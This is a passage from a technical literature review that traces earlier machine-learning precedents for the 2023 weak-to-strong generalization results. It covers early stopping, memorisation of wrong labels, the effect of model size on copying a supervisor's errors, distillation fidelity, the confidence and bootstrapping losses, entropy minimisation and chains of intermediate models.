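*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows how a student could first correct a weak supervisor's errors and then learn them. Like *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, it uses data with easy and hard patterns. In pictures of dogs, the easy pattern might be a face and the hard pattern a tail. The weak model correctly labels pictures that show a face and guesses on those that show only a tail. The strong model learns what tails mean from pictures that show both.

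The paper proves that with abundant data, the student reaches a point early in training where it gives the true label for every training example, including those its supervisor got wrong, and has close to zero error on new examples. In a simulation with 20,000 examples and a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate, the student reached near-perfect accuracy early on but got worse with further training. In such experiments, accuracy often fell to about the supervisor's level or lower.

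The researchers did not prove this decline, but their explanation extends the one by Liu and colleagues. Once the student has fitted the correct labels, they have little further effect on its training, and the wrongly labelled tail-only pictures become the main influence. Because these pictures all contain tails, fitting them damages what the student has learned about tails in general, which also makes it perform worse on new examples.

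Early stopping mattered less with less data. A student trained on 2,000 examples fitted all its weak labels and still outperformed its supervisor. A student trained on only 75 also fitted all its labels and did about as well as its supervisor.

An experiment with altered MNIST digits suggests the same thing. After 300 epochs of training, students were 1.4 points less accurate than their supervisors with 500 examples, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This would fit students copying their supervisors better as they get more labels, but results varied by up to 4 points between runs, so the trend is only suggestive.

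The simulations can't fully separate the two kinds of overfitting, because the students trained on the same examples hundreds or thousands of times. A related theory by Medvedev and colleagues (2025) removes this repetition by giving the student unlimited weakly labelled data. Early stopping becomes essential in that setting, even though the student has no fixed set of examples to memorise.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses the timing in more detail for networks that train only their final layer, on top of fixed random features. The student learns each part of the true answer at its own speed and picks up errors caused by the teacher's limited features more slowly. It can outperform its teacher by a wide margin only after it has learned the true answer and before it has picked up those errors.

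When that window occurs depends on the task. If the true answer has several parts, their windows may not overlap, in which case no single stopping time will suit them all. A stopping time that a developer finds on a task with known answers may therefore not work on other tasks.

The two theories differ on what a student can gain by stopping in time. In the 2026 paper, the student can remove errors that its teacher picked up by chance, but it can't recover anything the teacher was unable to represent. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the student learns a clue that its teacher can't use. That student can train its features, and it trains on many examples in which the hard clue appears next to an easy one. Whether real tasks contain enough such examples probably matters more than the stopping time.

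### Verdict: partial precedent

The older literature predicted the shape of the 2023 curves, but its usual explanation for the fall in accuracy was wrong for reward modelling. Studies of random label noise attributed the fall to memorisation, and Tänzer and colleagues' results suggested that a pretrained language model would take several epochs to memorise noisy labels.

The proof by Li and colleagues comes closer to explaining the 2023 findings, although they wrote it to explain memorisation. Gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones, whether the weak ones are errors in single examples or a supervisor's systematic errors. If pretraining makes the true answer a stronger pattern than the supervisor's systematic errors, a student will learn the true answer first and the errors later, even if it sees each example only once. Nobody seems to have drawn this conclusion before 2023.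 Burns and colleagues did not test it directly. A direct test would train a student for a single pass over unrepeated data and measure how quickly it learns each kind of supervisor error.

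## Model size and the copying of label errors

The students that overfitted most in the 2023 experiments were much larger than their supervisors. Yet Burns and colleagues also found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes on test questions than smaller ones did. They called this surprising, because training rewards a student for matching its supervisor and a larger model has more capacity to do so. Earlier research on label noise also gave reason to expect larger students to copy more mistakes, since it had shown that large networks easily fit wrong labels.

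The two 2023 findings are compatible, though the conflict with earlier research is harder to resolve. Overfitting here means a drop from the student's own best accuracy, and a larger student often reaches a higher best accuracy, so it can lose more. Suppose a supervisor gets 60% of questions right. A student of similar size might climb to 61% and stay there, while a much larger one reaches 71% and drops back to 66%. The larger student has lost 5 points to overfitting, but it can still repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

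### How often students agreed with their supervisors

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. With naive finetuning, agreement was high on all three families of tasks and at all model sizes, and it was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The student must therefore share some of the supervisor's mistakes, as in the SciQ experiment. If the supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 82%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 22%.

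Larger students agreed less with their supervisors on language tasks, chess and reward modelling. The trend was especially strong on questions that the supervisor got wrong. It also appeared when the team used cross-entropy to compare the two models' probabilities instead of their final answers.

Reward models seem to have copied more of their supervisor's mistakes than the language students did. The paper's chart of agreement on those mistakes starts at 40% for a language task but at 70% for reward modelling, so even the largest reward models probably repeated at least 70% of them. That fits their low PGR of about 10%.

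Burns and colleagues wrote that the trend appeared without early stopping, although they used weak labels to decide when to stop training the student models early on the language tasks. This probably makes little difference, because the chess and reward-modelling students were trained to the end and showed the same trend.

### What larger networks do with wrong labels

The best-known evidence that networks can learn wrong labels comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million weights still fitted all of them. It got 9.8% of the test images right, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes, although the researchers had not adjusted any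 settings for the task.

They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than their networks had.

The experiment is evidence about capacity but gives little evidence about the effect of size, because all the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random CIFAR-10 labels had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. All of them fitted more than 99% of the labels. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted the whole training set, including the wrong labels, and still learned from the correct ones, although test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that networks can do both, because classical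 theory predicts good performance on new data from simple models, and a network that can fit any labels isn't simple.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained narrow and wide versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs. When 15% of the labels were wrong at random, test error fell as the networks grew, then rose to a peak, and then fell again. The peak came at the size where a network could just about fit every training label. With no wrong labels, test error on CIFAR-10 only plateaued at that size.

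Their explanation is that a network at the peak has effectively only one way to fit all its labels, and fitting the wrong ones distorts its predictions everywhere. A larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training finds one that fits the wrong labels without much effect on other predictions. They offered this as an intuition, and theory supports it for linear models. If it is right, large networks can fit more wrong labels than small ones and still make fewer errors on new images.

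That result doesn't transfer directly to labels from a weak supervisor. When label errors are random, a network's error on new images moves in the same direction whether researchers measure it against noisy labels or true ones. With K classes and a share p of wrong labels spread evenly over the wrong classes,

error against noisy labels = p + (1 − pK/(K − 1)) × error against true labels

For ten classes and p = 0.15, if a network's true error falls from 20% to 10%, its error against noisy labels falls from about 32% to 23%. No such formula holds for labels from a weak supervisor, because the network can learn the supervisor's mistakes.

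Nakkiran and colleagues also hypothesized that, well away from the peak, any change that lets the training procedure fit more examples should reduce test error. If a weak supervisor provides both the training and test labels, lower test error means higher agreement with that supervisor, so the hypothesis would predict the opposite of the 2023 trend. But its evidence came from random label errors and from datasets with no added errors, so the 2023 result is a reason to doubt extending the hypothesis to weak supervisors, not the original findings.

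Two later papers describe more closely how model size affects the fitting of individual wrong labels. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), small image networks fitted mostly the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones. Large networks confidently predicted the wrong label for inputs close to a mislabelled image, so a memorised error can spread to similar new images. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports a related pattern in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (9 + 5 = 2). Small models often gave the true answer even to training problems with wrong labels, whereas larger models fitted the wrong labels but did better on new problems.

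### Memorisation in language models

For language models, the main evidence on size comes from ordinary text. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. They counted a piece of training text as memorised if the model's top prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word) was correct. Larger models needed fewer passes over WikiText-103, a dataset of about 103 million tokens, to memorise 90% of it, even when all the models used the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

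Larger models had memorised more of the training text by the time their predictions on held-out text began to get worse, so overfitting did not explain the difference. They also forgot less of what they had memorised.

These results are only indirect evidence that a larger student also learns its supervisor's wrong labels faster, because the text contained no deliberately wrong labels. The measure also counts every correct guess, including those a model could make without having seen the passage. Larger models are better at predicting unfamiliar text, so some of their advantage may not come from memorisation.

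The study also offers a possible reason why memorised errors might stay confined to particular examples. The models memorised nouns and numbers first, and the smallest model memorised faster when every training passage began with its own ID number. Tirumala and colleagues suggested that names and numbers work like such IDs because they help single out a passage. A student could memorise a wrong label in the same way, such as by linking it to a rare actor's name in a film review. That link would not affect reviews that don't mention the actor.

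### A gain from noisy web images

One earlier experiment is consistent with the 2023 trend. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues pretrained image networks on 300 million pictures that an algorithm had labelled from web data and user feedback. About 20% of the labels were wrong. For instance, the algorithm confused tortoises with tortoiseshell glasses.

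The researchers then finetuned the networks to find objects in photographs from COCO, a standard dataset. Despite the label errors, pretraining on the noisily labeled pictures gave better scores than pretraining on ImageNet, and the larger network gained more. The score rose by 1.87 percentage points for a 50-layer network and by 3 points for a 152-layer network.

This doesn't show that the larger network had copied fewer label errors, because Sun and colleagues did not compare the networks' mistakes with those in the web labels. The noisy dataset was about 250 times as large as ImageNet, and larger networks may simply make better use of more data. Finetuning also used a separate set of human labels for a different task, which could have hidden or removed errors from pretraining.

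### Students that fail to match their teachers

The closest earlier work on agreement between student and teacher is on distillation. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students only on a teacher's predictions and measured how often the two agreed on test images. Pavel Izmailov was later a lead researcher on the 2023 paper.

In several experiments the student had the same design as its teacher, so it had enough capacity to match the teacher perfectly, but it did not. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a student agreed with its teacher on only about 77% of test images. The teacher was right on about 70.5%.

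Longer training barely increased the student's agreement with the teacher. In a simplified version of the experiment, the two agreed on 79% of the training images after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the researchers started the student close enough to the teacher's final weights. Weights that matched the teacher therefore existed, but ordinary training from a random start did not find them.

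Imitation worked on an easier task. Stanton and colleagues trained a small digit-reading network on 200 images to about 85% accuracy, then used it to label a much larger collection for a student with the same architecture. With enough of these labels, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images and was no more accurate than the teacher.

More data had a similar, though weaker, effect on CIFAR-100. When the teacher labelled only a small set of images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As the researchers added artificial images with the teacher's labels, the student agreed with the teacher more and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

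The distillation results make it less surprising that the 2023 students did not copy everything, and Burns and colleagues cited them as a related observation. But these results do not explain why larger students copied less, because agreement with the teacher hardly changed when Stanton and colleagues tried larger students with several networks combined as the teacher.

Research since 2023 has also found that students copy their teachers incompletely, but the relation between copying and performance varies. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students never fully matched teachers of the same design, and on small datasets the students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no statistically significant relation for language models on reasoning tasks, though on two sets of arithmetic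 word problems, students that agreed more with their teachers tended to do worse. Both papers study ordinary distillation, in which copying can be useful because the teacher is good.

### Fitting labels and repeating errors

Zhang, Tirumala and their colleagues measured how well models fit their training examples, whereas the 2023 results on agreement between student and supervisor come from test inputs. This difference resolves much of the apparent conflict, because a larger student could fit more of the wrong labels in its training data and still repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes on new questions.

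The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Stanton and colleagues gave their CIFAR-100 students more artificial images, agreement with the teacher fell on the training data and rose on the test data. In another experiment, they rotated, flipped and recoloured the training images. Agreement on the training data dropped to 60% when the student and teacher had the same design. Yet agreement on test images was higher than in some other treatments where students fitted their training labels much better.

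This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain the trend. A larger student might also be better at learning the rule behind its supervisor's mistakes, and a sufficiently capable model should be able to predict exactly what a small one will say. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited finetuning data. Their experiment with the supervisor's verdict in the prompt supports this, since that setup made copying easy and students readily copied the errors. A fuller test would measure, for students of each size, how many wrong training labels they fit and how many of the supervisor's mistakes they repeat on new questions.

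### How many errors come from copying

On a yes-or-no task, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right. This makes it possible to calculate the student's accuracy from its agreement with the supervisor:

student accuracy = supervisor accuracy × agreement where the supervisor is right + supervisor error × disagreement where it is wrong

Rough readings from the 2023 charts for language tasks put the supervisor's accuracy at 60%. The student agrees with it on about 90% of the questions it gets right and, for a student of middling size, about 70% of those it gets wrong. The student's accuracy is then

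0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

For 100 questions, that means:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor right | 54 | 6 |
| Supervisor wrong | 12 | 28 |

The student corrects 12 of the supervisor's mistakes and adds 6 of its own, for a net gain of 6 points. It agrees with the supervisor on 82 questions, which is more than it answers correctly. On a yes-or-no task, this happens whenever a student repeats more than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

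In 2024, readers of the paper disagreed about what such figures mean. One attributed 28 of the student's 34 errors to copying and concluded that the supervisor's errors were already the main obstacle to better performance. Another cited the downward trend with size as evidence that larger models do not learn more of their supervisor's errors. A third objected that two models can make the same mistake without copying, because some questions are hard for both and similar models may have similar quirks. A student no larger than its supervisor would make nearly all of the same errors even after training on true labels.

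That objection is right, so 28 is an upper limit on the number of copied errors. The strong ceiling can provide a lower limit, because it is the same model trained on true labels. Apart from chance differences between training runs, the weak labels must have caused any error that the student makes and the ceiling does not. If the ceiling is 90% accurate, it gets 10 of the 100 questions wrong, so the student would have made at most 10 of the 28 shared mistakes anyway. The weak labels therefore caused at least 18, more than half of all the student's errors. With a ceiling of 80%, this lower limit drops to 8, and at 72% it reaches zero.

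Chess provides more direct evidence that weak labels can do harm. The models had seen chess games in pretraining, so they could suggest moves without any finetuning. Some large students solved fewer puzzles after learning from a much weaker supervisor than they had before finetuning, so the drop can't be explained by the same puzzles being hard for both models.

The trend with size is weaker evidence against copying than it looks, because part of it is arithmetic. Stanton and colleagues had warned that agreement depends on accuracy. If one model is right on 55% of inputs and another on 95%, they can agree on at most 60%, whether or not either learned from the other.

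The same limit applies to the 2023 students. If the supervisor is right on 60 out of 100 questions, a student that gets 66 right can repeat at most 34 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes, because it only gets 34 questions wrong. A student that gets 80 right can repeat at most 20. Larger students were generally more accurate on the language tasks, so they could repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The fall in agreement on these tasks therefore follows partly from the rise in accuracy.

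In chess, agreement also fell as students got larger, but so did PGR, and with the smallest supervisors accuracy hardly changed. A puzzle has many wrong moves, so a student that doesn't copy its supervisor's mistake can easily choose a different wrong move. It may also fail some puzzles that its supervisor solved.

Stanton and colleagues had already used a control that could separate copying from shared difficulty. They trained another student on an unrelated teacher's predictions and measured how well it agreed with the original teacher. It often agreed nearly as well as the original teacher's own student, so much of the apparent imitation was probably competent models giving the same answers.

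The strong ceiling is the natural control for weak-to-strong learning. Suppose the student repeats 70% of its supervisor's mistakes. If the ceiling makes 20% of the same mistakes, the weak labels account for the other 50 points, but if it makes 65% of them, the student has copied very little. The agreement charts in the 2023 paper leave out the ceiling, so they can't show how much students of each size copied.

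### Verdict: partial precedent for incomplete copying, none for the trend with size

By 2021, Stanton and colleagues had shown that a student model can fail to match its teacher despite having enough capacity, and that this failure can make the student more accurate. Their result is a partial precedent for the weak-to-strong findings because the students did not start with useful pretraining and, in most of the experiments, had no advantage over their teachers.

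The memorisation studies measured a different kind of copying, so their results on size only appear to contradict the 2023 findings. Stanton and colleagues measured the relevant kind and found that student size had almost no effect, although their teacher was a combination of networks and more accurate than the student. None of this older work gave reason to expect that larger students would repeat fewer of a weak supervisor's mistakes.

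The finding still adds less than it first seems to, because some of the fall in agreement follows from larger students being more accurate on the language tasks. Without the comparison to the strong ceiling, we can't tell how much of the rest reflects a weaker tendency to copy.

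## The confidence loss and relabelling by the student

Naive finetuning rewards a student for copying its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried to offset this with the confidence loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. It was their most successful method on language tasks. Its formula is almost the same as one that image-recognition researchers published in 2014.

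### How the loss works

On a yes-or-no task, let f be the probability that the student gives to "yes" and w the weak label, which is also a probability. The cross-entropy between the student's prediction and a target y is

CE(f, y) = −[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)]

Naive finetuning uses this with w as the target. The confidence loss adds a second target:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

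Here h is the student's current prediction, hardened to 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The second term treats h as a label, and α controls how much h counts.

The target y appears in the cross-entropy only as a multiplier, so the two terms combine into one:

loss = CE(f, (1 − α)w + αh)

The confidence loss is equivalent to ordinary training on labels that mix the weak label with the student's own hardened prediction. Suppose the weak supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, and the student gives it 0.6, which hardens to 1. With a weight of α = 0.75 on the student's hardened prediction, the new target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. Naive finetuning would pull the student's probability down towards 0.4, but the confidence loss pulls it up towards 0.85.

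Burns and colleagues set α, the weight on the student's own answers, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised it steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, which lets the student learn the task from the weak labels before that weight becomes large.

They also adjusted the threshold so that exactly half of the examples in each batch counted as "yes". If a batch of four has predictions of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a fixed threshold of 0.5 would label all four "yes", and training would reinforce the student's bias towards "yes". The balanced threshold labels the first two "yes" and the others "no". This method relies on knowing that the classes are balanced, which the team knew because they had balanced the datasets themselves, and it is practical only for tasks with few classes. It made little difference for most pairs of models but helped significantly in a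 few settings.

### What the loss achieved

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%, this increase would raise the student's accuracy from about 67.5% to nearly 84%. On many of the datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap.

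The confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning when the student was small. It also helped little, or did some harm, on datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on true labels.

Along with these gains, the student agreed with its supervisor less often, mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was lower than its accuracy, which means it repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss also reduced overfitting. For large gaps between the models, using true labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR under naive finetuning, but only about 5 under the confidence loss.

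### The bootstrapping loss of 2014

*Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) presents a way to train image classifiers when some labels are wrong or missing. Reed and Lee's group reasoned that once a network has learned what similar images have in common, its predictions provide some evidence against a label that doesn't fit. They therefore replaced each label with a mixture of the label and the network's current prediction. They took the name "bootstrapping" partly from the work of David Yarowsky, whose 1995 program learned to tell apart the meanings of words by labelling its own training examples.

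In the "hard" version of their loss, the target is

β × given label + (1 − β) × hardened prediction

If α = 1 − β and the given label is the weak label, this is the target of the confidence loss. Reed and colleagues also wrote out the yes-or-no case, for a network that decides whether each of many regions in a picture contains an object. Their formula is identical to the 2023 one except that its threshold is fixed at 0.5.

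Burns and colleagues pointed this out themselves. An appendix to their paper rewrites the confidence loss as a "self-bootstrapping loss" and relates it to the 2014 method. The differences lie in how the two teams used it:

| | Reed and colleagues | Burns and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given labels | Mostly hard | Soft |
| Weight on the student's hardened prediction | 0.2 (for digits) | 0.5 or 0.75 |
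| Start of training | Ordinary training on the noisy labels first | Weight rises from zero over the first 20% |
| Threshold for "yes" | 0.5 | Half of each batch |
| Student's prior knowledge | Little or none on two of the tasks | Pretraining on a large body of text |

The warm-up is a smaller change than it looks, because Reed and colleagues' student also learned from the noisy labels alone before its own predictions affected its training. They initialised it from a network already trained on those labels. They suggested changing the weight during training as future work.

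The larger weight matters more because it determines whether the target favours the student's answer or the supervisor's when they disagree. The table shows the target when the student's hardened prediction is 1 and the supervisor gives "no" the higher probability.

| Weight on the student's prediction | Weak label 0.4 | Weak label 0.2 | Weak label 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
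| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

When the weight α on the student's hardened prediction is 0.2, that prediction can change which class the training target favours only if the weak label is uncertain. If the weak label is hard, the loss only makes the target less extreme. At a weight of 0.75, the target always favours the student's predicted class, whatever the weak label. For the largest students, this is already true after about 13% of training, when α passes 0.5.

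The weak labels still have some influence after that. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the target is 0.4 higher when the supervisor is certain of "yes" and only 0.15 higher when it is certain of "no". Examples on which the two models agree therefore have a larger effect on the student's weights, and because the student uses the same weights for every example, this can still change its answers on others. But a student that is mostly wrong by this point will tend to reinforce its own errors. That may be why the confidence loss did not help small students, whose early predictions are probably not much better than the labels.

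Reed and colleagues saw this danger too. They warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce "a delusional agent".

### Earlier results with the bootstrapping loss

Reed and colleagues first tested the loss on the MNIST digits. In a varying share of the training images, they replaced each digit's label with another digit's according to a fixed rule. Hard bootstrapping was much more accurate than ordinary training. A "soft" version, which mixes in the network's probabilities rather than its single most likely label, was only slightly better overall than ordinary training.

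They then trained networks to recognise seven emotions in photographs of faces, a task on which people often disagree. Hard bootstrapping raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8%, and soft bootstrapping to 85.6%.

The largest gain came in finding people in photographs. The annotators had not marked every person, so ordinary training penalised the network for correctly finding someone they had missed. Hard bootstrapping raised average precision, a score that combines finding people with avoiding false alarms, from 30.9% to 44.6%. This experiment is the closest to the 2023 set-up, because the network had learned to locate objects of all kinds before training on pictures of people. However, that earlier training used human labels, and in the later labels the annotators missed people much more often than they marked people who weren't there.

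An existing method scored 44.1% on this task, nearly as well, by leaving the network's four most confident predictions for each picture out of the loss. Most of the benefit therefore came from not penalizing the network's confident predictions, and rewarding them added little.

On a broader test with 200 kinds of object, the best version of bootstrapping raised the score only from 39.8% to 40.3%.

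Later work was less favourable to the original loss. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced at random. They also tried a version that weighted the network's own prediction separately for each training example. Wrong labels take longer to learn, so they tend to produce a higher loss early in training. After each epoch, the researchers fitted two overlapping curves to the losses, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones, and used them to estimate the probability that each label was wrong. They used that probability as the weight.

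The table shows the best accuracy during training, followed by the accuracy at the end.

| Loss | 50% of labels randomised | 80% of labels randomised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 84.8%, then 55.9% | 67.8%, then 25.3% |
| Hard bootstrapping, fixed weight of 0.2 | 84.8%, then 56.4% | 68.0%, then 25.7% |
| Hard bootstrapping, weight set for each example | 84.8%, then 65.0% | 71.7%, then 64.2% |

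With a fixed weight, the bootstrapping loss did almost nothing. The likely reason is that a weight of 0.2 on the network's own prediction leaves 80% of the target on the wrong label, so a network that can memorise labels will eventually predict it. Its hardened prediction is then the wrong label too, which makes the whole target wrong. When the weight is close to 1 for suspicious labels, the network can keep its earlier answer.

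*L2B* (2022), a later paper on noisy labels, makes a similar criticism. It reports that the original loss is sensitive to the choice of weight, and that using a single weight for all examples doesn't stop a network from fitting wrong labels and can even produce poor corrections. To address this, it uses a small validation set to guide training.

Arazo and colleagues also faced the problem that the balanced threshold addresses. At high noise levels, a network that trains mainly on its own predictions can reduce its loss by giving the same answer to every input. They added a penalty, taken from earlier work by Daiki Tanaka and colleagues, that grows as the network's average prediction departs from the expected share of each class. With two equally common classes, the penalty is zero if the predictions average 50% "yes" and about 0.51 if they average 90%. The balanced threshold uses the same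 expected shares to choose the hardened predictions. The penalty and the individual weights, combined with a technique that blends pairs of training images, brought final accuracy at 80% noise to 86.6%.

Their method had more trouble with realistic errors. On Clothing1M, the collection of shopping images, it reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with just over 69% for cross-entropy and 72.2% for the best method at the time. The researchers found that a pretrained network, finetuned for one epoch, easily fitted the wrong labels, so the loss no longer distinguished them well from correct ones. They attributed this to the structure in the errors and the small learning rate. A weak supervisor's errors are also structured, and the 2023 students were also pretrained models that trained briefly, so this result gave little reason to expect a gain of more than 50 points of PGR.

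*A Light CNN for Deep Face Representation with Noisy Labels* (2015) is also an early precedent for a pretrained network that corrects its own labels. The researchers trained a face-recognition network on one dataset, finetuned it on a second, much noisier one, and used it to relabel the noisier data. They then retrained the network and used it to build a cleaned version of the data. The relabelling happened between rounds of training, not inside the loss. The network had also been pretrained with labels on the same kind of task, whereas the 2023 students had learned only to predict text.

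### Entropy and pseudo-labels

In the main text of their paper, Burns and colleagues compared the confidence loss to an even older idea from semi-supervised learning, in which some training examples have true labels and the rest have none. In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed training a classifier to fit the true labels and also to be confident on the unlabelled examples. They measured lack of confidence by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is

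H(f) = −f log f − (1 − f) log(1 − f)

Entropy is highest at f = 0.5 and zero when the classifier is certain. Penalising entropy moves the boundary between the classes away from crowded regions, where it would leave many examples with f near 0.5. This helps if the classes form separate groups.

Replacing h in the confidence loss with the student's unhardened prediction f gives soft bootstrapping. The second term becomes α × CE(f, f), which equals α × H(f). Soft bootstrapping is therefore cross-entropy plus an entropy penalty, as Reed and colleagues noted.

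Hardening the student's prediction changes which examples affect training most. This table shows how strongly each loss term pushes the student towards "yes", measured as the slope of the loss with respect to the student's raw score before it is converted into a probability. It assumes equal weights and a threshold of 0.5.

| Student's probability for "yes" | Push from hardened prediction | Push from entropy penalty |
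| --- | --- | --- |
| Just above 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Training on hardened predictions changes the model's outputs most on examples where it is undecided, while an entropy penalty hardly changes those outputs. This could explain why hard bootstrapping did better than soft in the experiments of 2014 and 2019. Burns and colleagues also tried an entropy penalty and a simpler penalty that favors predictions far from 0.5. Both helped in early experiments that trained only a linear classifier on the model's features, but they generally did worse than the confidence loss when the whole model was trained. They also did badly when one class was much more common than the other.

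In *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013), the network labelled the unlabelled images with its own most likely class at every training step and trained on these hardened predictions as if they were true labels. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, this cut the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2%. Adding unsupervised pretraining, in which the network first learned to restore corrupted images, lowered it to 10.5%. Lee described the method as equivalent to an entropy penalty. Both push the network's predictions in the same direction, but the table shows that they differ in strength.

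The warm-up of the confidence loss also comes from this literature. Grandvalet and Bengio advised increasing the weight of the entropy term slowly, so that training would not settle early on a poor solution. Lee kept the weight of the pseudo-labels at zero for the first 100 epochs, then raised it steadily until epoch 600. According to Lee, too high a weight disrupts learning even from the labelled examples, while too low a weight wastes the unlabelled ones.

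In both studies, however, the student's own predictions were used only where labels were missing, so they never conflicted with a label on the same example. True labels also limited the damage if the method's assumption was false. Grandvalet and Bengio tested a case in which the boundary between the classes ran through the middle of each group of points. Cross-validation on the true labels set the weight of the entropy term close to zero, and the classifier did about as well as one trained on the labelled examples alone. A developer with only weak labels cannot run this check, although Burns and colleagues did use true labels while developing their methods.

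The gains from entropy minimization were modest. Across 75 artificial problems, it lowered the average error rate from 14.9% to 14.1%. The same kind of classifier trained with every label known had an error rate of 10.4%, so entropy minimization closed about 18% of the gap. On photographs of facial expressions, it lowered the error rate from 53.6% to 52.0%, which is within the margin of error.

### A chain of intermediate models

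The confidence loss lets a student correct its supervisor's labels while it trains. Burns and colleagues also tried correcting them in stages, using a chain of intermediate models in which each model labels new data for the next larger model.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested bootstrapping, in which a chain of increasingly large models each learns from the labels of the one before. The test used chess puzzles, where naive finetuning worked much better across small gaps between supervisor and student than across large ones. Each chain had two intermediate models and used a new set of 50,000 puzzles at every step. As the gap widened, the student's accuracy levelled off under naive finetuning but kept rising with bootstrapping, which helped the largest students most.

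An invented example shows why small steps can help. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, and three larger models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on true labels. If the largest model learns directly from the supervisor's labels with a PGR of 5%, it solves 23%. If each model instead learns from the labels of the next smaller one, with a PGR of 40% at each step, the three models solve 28%, 41% and 56%.

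The chain improved results only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues found this unsurprising, because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap widened. But the same arithmetic suggests that a chain should help even when PGR is constant. For example, a reward-modelling supervisor might be 60% accurate, the larger models might have ceilings of 64%, 68% and 72%, and PGR might be 10% at every step. The largest model would then reach 61.2% if the supervisor trained it directly and 62.2% at the end of the chain, which would almost double the PGR.

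The calculation assumes that an intermediate model supervises as well as an equally accurate model trained on true labels, and that assumption is probably wrong. The intermediate model learned some of its errors from the first supervisor, and an error that one pretrained model has copied may be easy for the next to copy.

The closest theoretical precedent is *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020), in which Kumar, Ma and Liang studied classifiers whose data changes over time. They trained a model to tell male from female students in American high-school portraits from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years but only 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it on its own labels for the later portraits raised accuracy to 77%. Accuracy reached 84% when the model instead labelled portraits from the intervening decades in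 chronological groups and was retrained on each group before labelling the next.

In their theorem, the upper limit on the model's loss more than doubles with every small step, and they constructed a case in which the loss does grow exponentially. Gradual training is still worthwhile when one large step would fail. That matches the 2023 pattern fairly well, since the chain helped on chess, where large steps failed, and did little on language tasks, where they already worked.

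Kumar and colleagues also found that only some kinds of intermediate step help. Mixing a growing share of the final portraits into the early ones did not, because the added portraits were just as unfamiliar to the model. In the chess experiments, though, the model changed while the puzzles came from the same source throughout. The theory does not cover a student that is more capable than the model that labelled its data.

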